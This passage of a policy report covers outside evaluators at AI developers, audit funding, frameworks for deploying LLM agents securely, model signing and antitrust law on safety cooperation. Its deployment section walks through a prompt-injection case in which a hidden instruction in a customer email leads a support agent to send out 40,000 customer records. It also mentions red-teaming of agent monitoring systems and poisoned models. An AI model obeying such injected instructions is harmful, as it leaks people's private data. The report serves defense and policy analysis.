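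| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring, for that run | Findings within the agreed scope, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and researchers; six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
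| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, for monitoring and repairing training runs | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Most of the details about OpenAI come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article by thezvi that quotes the agreements at length. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had also proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, with the Hugging Face attack as one example of the incidents it would study, but OpenAI narrowed the work.

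The rules on conversations with employees may matter as much as the list of documents, because an employee can tell an evaluator which test the company never ran, and the files might not show that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, which an employee who wants to report a superior is unlikely to accept.

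Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, but they can't tell from that whether the omitted information was serious. OpenAI responded to critics by pointing out that the field has no standards for this kind of work. It said evaluators can ask to meet more employees and that it expects to extend the relationships over time.

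Anthropic's terms are stronger on access and publication. METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners.

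An evaluator that works at several companies can compare them. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a later team from METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, and evaluators can try a method that exposes a gap at one company on the next. Developers worry that evaluators could also carry secrets between companies. METR separates its teams, so even its own researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would protect secrets but make it much harder to compare companies.

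Evaluators can also be easier to steal from than developers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Every outside organisation with access to unreleased models has to defend itself about as well as the developer does.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House accord that six companies signed in September also includes outside checks among its four commitments. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" is then supposed to assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's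 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

On 3 December 2026 the White House and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, when the board committees should also have met to review compliance.

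The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is odd because an audit compares a company with stated criteria. The auditors could use that month to list each company's controls or help write the standards, although an auditor that helps write a standard will later have to judge its own work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six firms with different criteria, and all six could pass without anyone being able to tell which company is the most careful.

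The commitment also doesn't specify how much an auditor must examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four evaluators as support for its obligations under the accord. Their work is valuable, but a six-week study of one set of tests falls far short of an opinion on whether the company's controls work as a whole. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

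### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for each company to pay its own auditor. This needs no new institution and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. But an auditor that wants to be hired again may soften its findings.

Credit ratings provide unusually direct evidence on whether an evaluator's judgments depend on who pays for them. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. A 2012 study by the economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies and its ratings rose to about the same level. The study can't show that the higher ratings were wrong, but the timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings.

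Financial auditors face a similar conflict when they also sell other services. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that later proved badly misleading. The US Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. An AI evaluator has a comparable conflict if it also helps a developer debug its models, and Goodfire's work for OpenAI is close to this arrangement.

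Under a common levy, all developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

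The experiment changed the payment, the choice of auditor and the checks at once, so a levy alone might have a much smaller effect. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developer. A levy works best when nobody can refuse to pay it. If six companies share a cost of $60 million equally, each pays $10 million. If two leave, the other four pay $15 million each, which gives them more reason to leave.

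Public funding makes evaluators financially independent of developers, but they still need the developers' cooperation. CAISI tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, so the company could stop cooperating if it disliked the results. Governments may also have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, and their priorities can change with a new administration.

METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the developers' models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a developer can't threaten its budget. However, donors decide how much auditing the industry gets, and they have no obligation to keep giving.

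Auditors with independent funding still depend on companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access. METR and Redwood were cautious over the Hugging Face report because they worried about whether companies would let investigators in next time, not because of fees. An auditor would be freer to criticise if someone other than the company's management decided whether it could return.

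US law requires a listed company to have a committee of independent directors that hires its financial auditor, sets the auditor's fee and can dismiss it, though the company still pays for the audit. Under the accord, a board committee at each AI company receives the auditor's reports. The six companies could also let those committees choose the auditors without a new law, but the committees are not due to meet until a month after the auditors are hired.

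## Common frameworks for deploying models securely

A secure deployment framework lists the risks of running a model, gives a control for each risk, and explains how to check that the control is in place. A company that connects an LLM to its own systems can use the framework to decide what to set up first, and an auditor can check the company against it. For example, an assistant might email customer data to a stranger. The control could be a mail server rule that blocks unknown addresses, and the check is to have the assistant email an unknown address and see whether the server blocks the message.

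Checks are often the least developed part of a framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that there are still no standard benchmarks or test methods for many security problems with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

### One hostile email

Suppose a furniture wholesaler connects an LLM agent to its support mailbox and its database of 40,000 customers so that the agent can answer questions about orders. A message arrives that looks like a complaint about a late sofa but contains hidden instructions to look up every customer and send the records to the sender. Without controls, the agent may send all 40,000 records.

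Limiting the agent's permissions does the most to contain the damage. If the database lets the agent open only the record that matches the sender's verified address, the attacker gets at most one record, even if the message completely fools the model. An attacker who has taken over a real customer's mailbox can still get that customer's record. A rule that lets the agent email only people who have emailed it would not help, because the attacker has already emailed it.

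The Forum's brief uses a similar attack to illustrate what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed rule is never to give an agent all three at once. Cedar's agent needs all three, so to follow this rule Cedar would have to limit what the agent does, perhaps by having staff send the replies or by letting the agent serve only known customers. The Forum accepts that such limits make agents less useful.

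Cedar can also try to separate trusted from untrusted text. The model receives Cedar's instructions and the customer's email together, so it can confuse them. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, and Cedar's software can mark the email to show its origin. Both measures make an attack less likely to work. But if one hostile message in 100 still succeeds and the attacker sends 200, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent.

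A design called CaMeL separates the two more strictly. It turns the trusted request into a short program, such as "find the sender's order, write a reply, send it to the sender". Other software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any step that breaks Cedar's rules. The hostile email can't add a search of the whole database. It might still corrupt the reply, for example by getting the agent to promise a refund, and the protection also depends on Cedar's rules being right.

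The Frontier Model Forum calls CaMeL and limited permissions deterministic controls because they apply regardless of what the model outputs. Training, marking and filters are probabilistic. The Forum recommends using both kinds and advises against relying on detection alone.

Human approval is often less safe than it sounds. If the agent sends 400 replies a day and a staff member spends ten seconds on each, approving them takes over an hour, and the person will probably start clicking without reading. The Forum warns that this can create an illusion of oversight. Cedar could instead require approval only when a reply contains data from more than one customer. That might happen five times a day, which is few enough for a person to read each reply properly, but an attacker who guesses the rule can avoid review by asking for one record per message.

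Logging can stop the attack only if a person or program monitors the log in real time. Afterwards, the log can greatly reduce the damage. If it shows that 212 records left the company, Cedar can warn those 212 customers instead of all 40,000. Cedar can also check whether the agent saved the hostile instruction in its memory, where it could take effect again days after Cedar blocked the sender. The log is reliable only if the agent can't alter it, and Cedar must also protect it because it contains customers' data.

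### Who writes the guidance

Cedar can set permissions and keep logs, but only the model's developer can retrain it. Much of the joint guidance therefore covers who is responsible for each task. Six groups produce or coordinate this guidance.

| Group | Members | Resources | Main output | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | More than 45 partner organisations in July 2025 | Corporate sponsors | Papers on agents, model signing, incident response and shared responsibility | The Frontier Model Forum cites its work on agents |
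| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Over 30,000 people and organisations | Corporate sponsors | Lists of the top ten risks for LLM applications and for agents | The Forum cites the agent list; security companies explain the LLM list to customers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Its members | Practices for agents, June 2026 | Some developers already use measures it describes |
| MOSAIC | Eight charter members | No funding announced at launch | Common terms and a map of existing standards | Map in beta in April 2026 |
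| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations in August 2026 | Software and staff from members | Open-source security tools | Rapid growth in membership |
| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations at its founding | Members' expertise, data, models and facilities | Measurement methods and draft standards | Members commented on federal guidance |

None of these signs shows how many companies like Cedar follow the guidance. Several show only that one group that writes guidance has read another group's.

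CoSAI is a project of OASIS, the standards body behind STIX. It has grown well beyond its founding sponsors since its launch in 2024, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025). OASIS Open (2026) announced that Meta joined Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and others as a top-level sponsor in February 2026. The coalition's recent papers cover agents' identities and access rights, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data. In May it published a framework for dividing security responsibilities (CoSAI, 2026).

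OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community long known for its list of common flaws in web applications. It also publishes a list for LLM applications, which is easier to use than a long technical paper. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means an agent can do more than its task requires. Cedar's unprotected agent has all three problems. The rest of the list covers supply chains, poisoned data and models, runaway consumption of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the numerical representations used to search text, and careless handling of a model's output.

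For this edition, OWASP analysed security incidents for the first time (7,714 of them), though a community vote still largely determines the list. The votes and the data disagreed in places, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Incident data is a useful check on experts' impressions, but it may undercount prompt injection, because a company that discovers a data leak may never learn that a hidden instruction caused it.

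The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also introduced an Agent Control Standard in September and named F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as new sponsors. Some sponsors of these groups sell security products, so they may gain customers when a list draws attention to a risk.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted the SAFE exchange, produces software as well as guidance. It began on 27 July with more than 35 founding members (StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*) and had more than 120 by the time SAFE was announced on 4 August (NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*). This growth shows interest, but membership is little indication of how much a company will contribute. Nvidia supplied the first tool, NOOA, an open-source framework meant to make agents easier to test, trace and audit (Linux Foundation's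 *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026)). Cedar could use this kind of tool to reconstruct what its agent did. The Linux Foundation was a partner from the start, so the September handover formalised a role it already had (Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026)).

NIST's consortium began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and put more emphasis on innovation and adoption. The consortium announced six task groups, including one that drafts standards for testing AI systems and another that writes templates for documenting models and data. A presidential order of 29 September then directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). Some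 later reports call the group the NIST SI Consortium, but the title of NIST's membership page still included "AI Consortium" on 20 October.

The consortium's work was due to resume in earnest in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Members can tell outsiders little about the work, because they may describe their participation only in a fixed statement, and NIST must clear any article they plan to publish.

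In at least one sign of activity, members of a task group on agents commented on ten voluntary practices that NIST issued with CISA and the National Security Agency for handling incidents during training and testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). However, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the task group as one NIST still plans to convene, so it may have been only loosely organised when its members commented.

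### How model signing works

If Cedar downloads an open model to run on its own computers, it needs to know that the files are the ones the developer released. An attacker who breaks into a download site could replace them with a version containing a hidden flaw. CoSAI's September 2025 paper covers model signing, which addresses this problem.

The developer computes a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings, then lists the file names with their hashes and signs the whole list. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases, or leave one out, and every signature would still be valid.

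The developer signs the list with a secret number that matches a public one. In a toy example, the list's own fingerprint is 5, the secret number is 7, and the public numbers are 3 and 33.

- The developer computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. This is the signature.
- Cedar computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the list's fingerprint.

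If an attacker changes the list and its fingerprint becomes 6, the signature no longer matches. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret number from the public ones.

The developer records the signature in a public log designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. A thief who steals the secret number and signs a false release must either log the signature, where the developer can spot it, or offer a release with no entry, which Cedar can reject.

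Before loading the model, Cedar checks the signature and the log, computes the hash of every file it received and compares the results with the list. It should reject the release if any file is missing, added or different. Cedar also has to get the developer's public numbers from a source it trusts, because an attacker who compromised the download site could have replaced any numbers posted there too.

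A successful check proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of the secret number signed them, but not that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and the files will pass. An old release with a known weakness also keeps its valid signature, so Cedar needs to check the version too. A correctly signed model can still obey the hidden instruction in the complaint about the sofa.

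Signing is most useful to companies that download models and to developers that move weights between their own systems. Customers who use a hosted model over the internet never receive the files, so they have nothing to check. Checking a signature reveals any change to a genuine release, whereas the shared lists of malicious hashes used in threat intelligence catch only files already identified as harmful.

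### Overlapping frameworks

A company looking for advice can easily find too much. OWASP would classify the excessive permissions of Cedar's agent as "excessive agency", while the Frontier Model Forum discusses the remedy under "restrict agent scope". In this case the advice is much the same, but Cedar has to read both documents to learn that. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says in the institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) that defenders have complained for two years that conflicting guidance slows them down.

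MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) is an attempt to reduce fragmentation among AI security frameworks without writing another one. It began at a meeting that OWASP's AI Exchange and SANS convened in April 2026. The participants plan to agree on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean and to tell one another what they are working on. Charter members include NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance and two OWASP projects, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). Some coordination also happens on CoSAI's technical steering committee, where CoSAI has given OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance seats.

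The AI Exchange contributes a map built on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links related entries in different standards through shared topics. Comparing ten frameworks pair by pair would take 45 comparisons, whereas linking each to a common list takes ten sets of links. When one framework changes, only one set of links needs updating instead of nine. OWASP's new LLM list also comes with links to NIST's frameworks, MITRE ATLAS and a catalogue of software weaknesses (OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026)).

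A map between frameworks makes their advice easier to find but doesn't resolve their disagreements. Two frameworks may both cover logging, but one may require a record of every action and the other only a record of failures. A company that meets the weaker requirement could wrongly conclude from the map that it has met both.

Frameworks that agree with one another can still miss a danger. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told NIST that a system can be approved because each component is certified, even though its agents cause harm together. Suppose Cedar splits its agent in two to avoid the lethal trifecta. One agent reads customers' emails and the database but can't send anything outside. The other can send email but reads only notes from the first. Each agent follows the rule by itself, but a hostile message can make the first write a note that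 the second sends to the attacker.

### Whether frameworks prevent incidents

The groups' announcements offer no evidence that companies using their frameworks suffer fewer incidents. SANS argues that fragmentation contributes to real incidents, citing its own survey, in which 27% of organisations reported breaches directly linked to gaps in their teams' skills. But a skills gap is a different problem from conflicting guidance, and staff who lack the skills to defend a network might struggle even with a single perfect framework.

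Simple incident counts could give the wrong answer. Suppose Cedar has ten incidents in a year and notices three. It then adopts a framework and improves its logging, and the next year it has six incidents and notices five. Its recorded incidents have risen by two thirds even though its actual incidents have fallen by 40%. Comparing companies that use a framework with companies that don't is also misleading, because early adopters may already have been more careful.

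A fairer test would give the same framework to some randomly chosen companies a year before the others and have outsiders attack both groups' agents with the same hostile messages. This would measure resistance to known attacks without relying on each company to notice them. It would also show whether companies had implemented the controls or only adopted the document.

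## What competition law and information-sharing law allow

The companies that share attack reports, test one another's models and write common frameworks are mostly competitors, and agreements between competitors face close scrutiny under US antitrust law. Felstead thinks most cooperation on AI safety would probably survive a legal challenge, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model might not. Lawyers who are unsure what the law allows often advise companies to do less than it permits.

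### How the Sherman Act works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would ban almost all contracts.

A violation also requires an agreement. If Birch sees Alder delay a model and independently decides to do the same, neither company breaks section 1, even though customers wait just as long as they would under an agreement. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and a court can infer one from messages and meetings.

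Courts judge agreements in two main ways. They treat some, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal per se. The court then doesn't ask whether the agreement did any harm, and good intentions are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff first has to show harm. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

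Suppose two AI companies write a joint test for jailbreaks. A plaintiff would struggle to show that this harms competition, because a shared test doesn't obviously raise prices or reduce choice. If the companies also told each other their launch dates, the plaintiff could argue that the test didn't require them to share that information.

Safety concerns may not justify an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. An AI developer that says competition forces it to release models too early makes a similar argument.

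Felstead points to a more helpful case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The Supreme Court declined to hold a college sports association's restrictions per se illegal, because teams must agree on some rules before they have any games to sell. But the association still lost under the rule of reason, and AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, and only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can also sue. Customers and competitors bring most antitrust cases and can normally recover three times their losses. A company with the federal government's informal approval can therefore still be sued.

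Even a small chance of a lawsuit can deter companies from sharing useful threat intelligence. Suppose exchanging jailbreaks with Birch is worth $50,000 to Alder but carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost Alder $100 million. The expected legal cost is $100,000, twice the benefit. If clearer law cut the chance to one in 10,000, the expected cost would fall to $10,000 and sharing would be worthwhile.

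### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing attack data | Rule of reason, low risk | Adding prices or business plans, or jointly refusing to serve a customer |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason, low risk for released models | Access to unreleased models that reveals a rival's plans |
| Joint research | Rule of reason, usually low risk | Agreeing not to do separate research |
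| Exchanging release plans | Rule of reason, high risk | Any sign that the companies adjusted their dates in response |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | A bare promise to wait, with no joint project that needs it |

The competition-law risk depends more on what else the companies learn or promise than on whether they call the work "safety". To defend against a jailbreak, Birch needs to know the attack, the model version and the success rate, but not that Alder will launch a new model in March. Testing a rival's unreleased model is harder to keep separate from business plans, because the tester sees what the model can do and can guess that a launch is near.

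Joint research is usually easy to defend, but the law doesn't approve it automatically, because firms that plan their research together can sometimes profit by doing less of it, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Alder could test for biological risks while Birch tests for cyber risks, but they would go too far if Alder took all the business customers and Birch all the consumers, because that would be allocating a market. Felstead warns that a minimum price for safer models would count as price fixing, even if the companies spent the extra money on safety research.

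Exchanging release plans is risky under antitrust law because a company that knows its rival won't launch until June has less reason to hurry. Antitrust enforcers fear this effect, which is also what people who want AI companies to slow down hope to achieve.

### Four ways to pause

In a 2023 paper, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for AI developers called coordinated pausing. Each model is tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too. The developers investigate, add safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which Felstead assesses under the Sherman Act.

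In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but Birch can carry on while Alder waits.

In the second, developers sign a contract to pause whenever a model fails. The contract would bind Birch, but it is also an agreement between competitors to restrict output, so a court could find it illegal per se.

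In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If Alder's model fails, the auditor tells Birch, and Birch's contract requires it to pause. The developers have no contract with each other, but one company's failure still restricts the other's output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests could help the companies argue for the rule of reason, though the outcome would be uncertain.

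In the fourth case, a law or regulator requires the pause, and complying doesn't violate antitrust law. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

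The more firmly a private scheme commits developers to pause, the more it looks like an illegal agreement. A promise in OpenAI's charter has the same problem. It says that if a careful project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other developer would presumably have to accept its help, and that could create an agreement.

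### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had similar fears about sharing cyber threat information. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. It covered technical information such as threat signatures, not prices, costs or business plans. Such a statement sets out how the agencies intend to use their powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and companies remained uneasy enough that Congress passed the 2015 Act about 20 months later.

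Under the 2015 Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another against cyber threats, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules. One rule requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act still forbids price fixing and the exchange of price or cost information.

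Whether a jailbreak is a "cyber threat indicator" depends on the attack. The Act's definition includes methods of defeating a security control, but only if the control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. The Act also excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service.

| What Alder wants to share | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
|---|---|
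| A hidden instruction that makes an assistant send out customers' contacts | Very probably, because it threatens the confidentiality of data |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write malicious code for use against a hospital | Probably, if Alder can link it to a threat to the hospital's systems |
| A jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a bomb | Doubtful, because the safeguard protects people outside the system |
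| Accounts that collect answers to train a copy of the model | Unclear, because the copier may only be breaking terms of service |
| A test showing that a model can help design a pathogen | Probably not, because nobody has attacked anything |

No court appears to have settled these cases. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but recommends an express rule for AI. According to the Just Security article, the Act doesn't cover current AI risks. That claim seems too broad for prompt injections that steal data, but about right for dangerous capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes.

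The Act's protection is also temporary. Congress has let the Act lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill, runs only to 11 December 2026. If the Act lapses again, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not information they share afterwards.

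Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would keep the Act in force through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that section. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities are among the industries that want the liability protections to continue. Adding a definition of AI would not by itself make every jailbreak a cyber threat indicator.

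The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate version failed to advance that month (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with stopgap funding (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Two days later, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that stopgap funding would continue into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). If Congress attaches the 2015 Act to the stopgap funding, as it did in September, companies will gain a few more months of protection, far short of the nine years in section 1706.

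### Protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is a better fit for joint testing and research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they win.

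The NCRPA covers experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research information. Alder and Birch could therefore notify the agencies of a contract to develop attacks and run them on both models. But the guarantee applies only to companies that make or carry out a contract, so it does little for a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and wants to call a rival's security team immediately. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, which would include most agreements to delay a release. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for time-limited pauses that respond to an identified danger and are open to review.

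Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it doesn't currently intend to challenge the plan, say that it might object, or decline to give a view. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Either process can take months, and the model may be obsolete by then. A favourable letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. These letters are more useful for a standing arrangement, such as an exchange with fixed rules, than for an urgent warning.

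Until December 2024, companies could also consult the two agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. The largest AI developers would probably have failed both tests if they all joined the same project. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse agreements outside the safety zones, so their withdrawal left companies with less guidance.

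In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Research groups including RAND asked the agencies to address AI security, according to Just Security. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, but companies were still waiting for it.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would change

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would go further than guidance. Schiff and Banks, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), define six kinds of risk:

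- theft, distillation, weaponisation or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down AI;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above;
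- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

The list would settle several doubtful cases under the 2015 Act. It covers a model that can help design a pathogen, even if nobody has attacked the model, and a jailbreak that gets such help from a model with safeguards. It would not cover a jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult customers. Distillation by a French start-up would also fall outside the list unless it created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms.

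The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks, and assistance in dealing with them, without violating antitrust law. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the exemption could also cover pooled computing and engineers. The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, so any other purposes could play only an insubstantial part. A recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. The bill protects only against antitrust claims, so a customer whose prompts a company shared could still sue under privacy law.

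A separate provision covers agreements to delay a release. Suppose Alder and Birch both have new models that can help design a pathogen, and they agree to wait 60 days while they improve their filters. Before starting, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk is and what they plan to restrict, but they would not need its approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. It also keeps the notice secret, so customers might never learn that two competitors had agreed to hold back a product.

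If a customer sued over the delay, Alder and Birch would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. An email from a Birch manager celebrating the extra time to catch up with Alder would make that harder. Mixed motives are likely, because a joint delay almost always helps whichever company is behind.

The same requirement could complicate cooperation against distillation, one of the main reasons for the bill. A court would have to decide whether protecting the developers' revenue was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose. The information-sharing exemption also doesn't permit boycotts, so developers would be safer exchanging evidence about an account and letting each company decide for itself whether to close it.

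The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The bill would shield the companies only if they proved their defence. Even then, the court could stop the conduct if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. Those risks might increase if two careful developers paused and a careless rival took the lead.

### The Latta amendment and the defence bill

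Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar exemption a month earlier. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) covers nearly the same risks and also makes companies prove good faith and an exclusive purpose. It differs mainly on delays and enforcement.

| | Schiff–Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for delays | Companies may coordinate and enter into agreements | Companies may exchange information and assistance to coordinate their strategies |
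| Advance notice goes to | The Justice Department | The Justice Department and the FTC |
| Who can seek an injunction | The attorney general | The attorney general or the FTC |
| When enforcers can overcome the protection | The companies can't prove their defence, or their conduct is likely to increase overall risk (injunctions only) | Either agency decides that the companies acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive |

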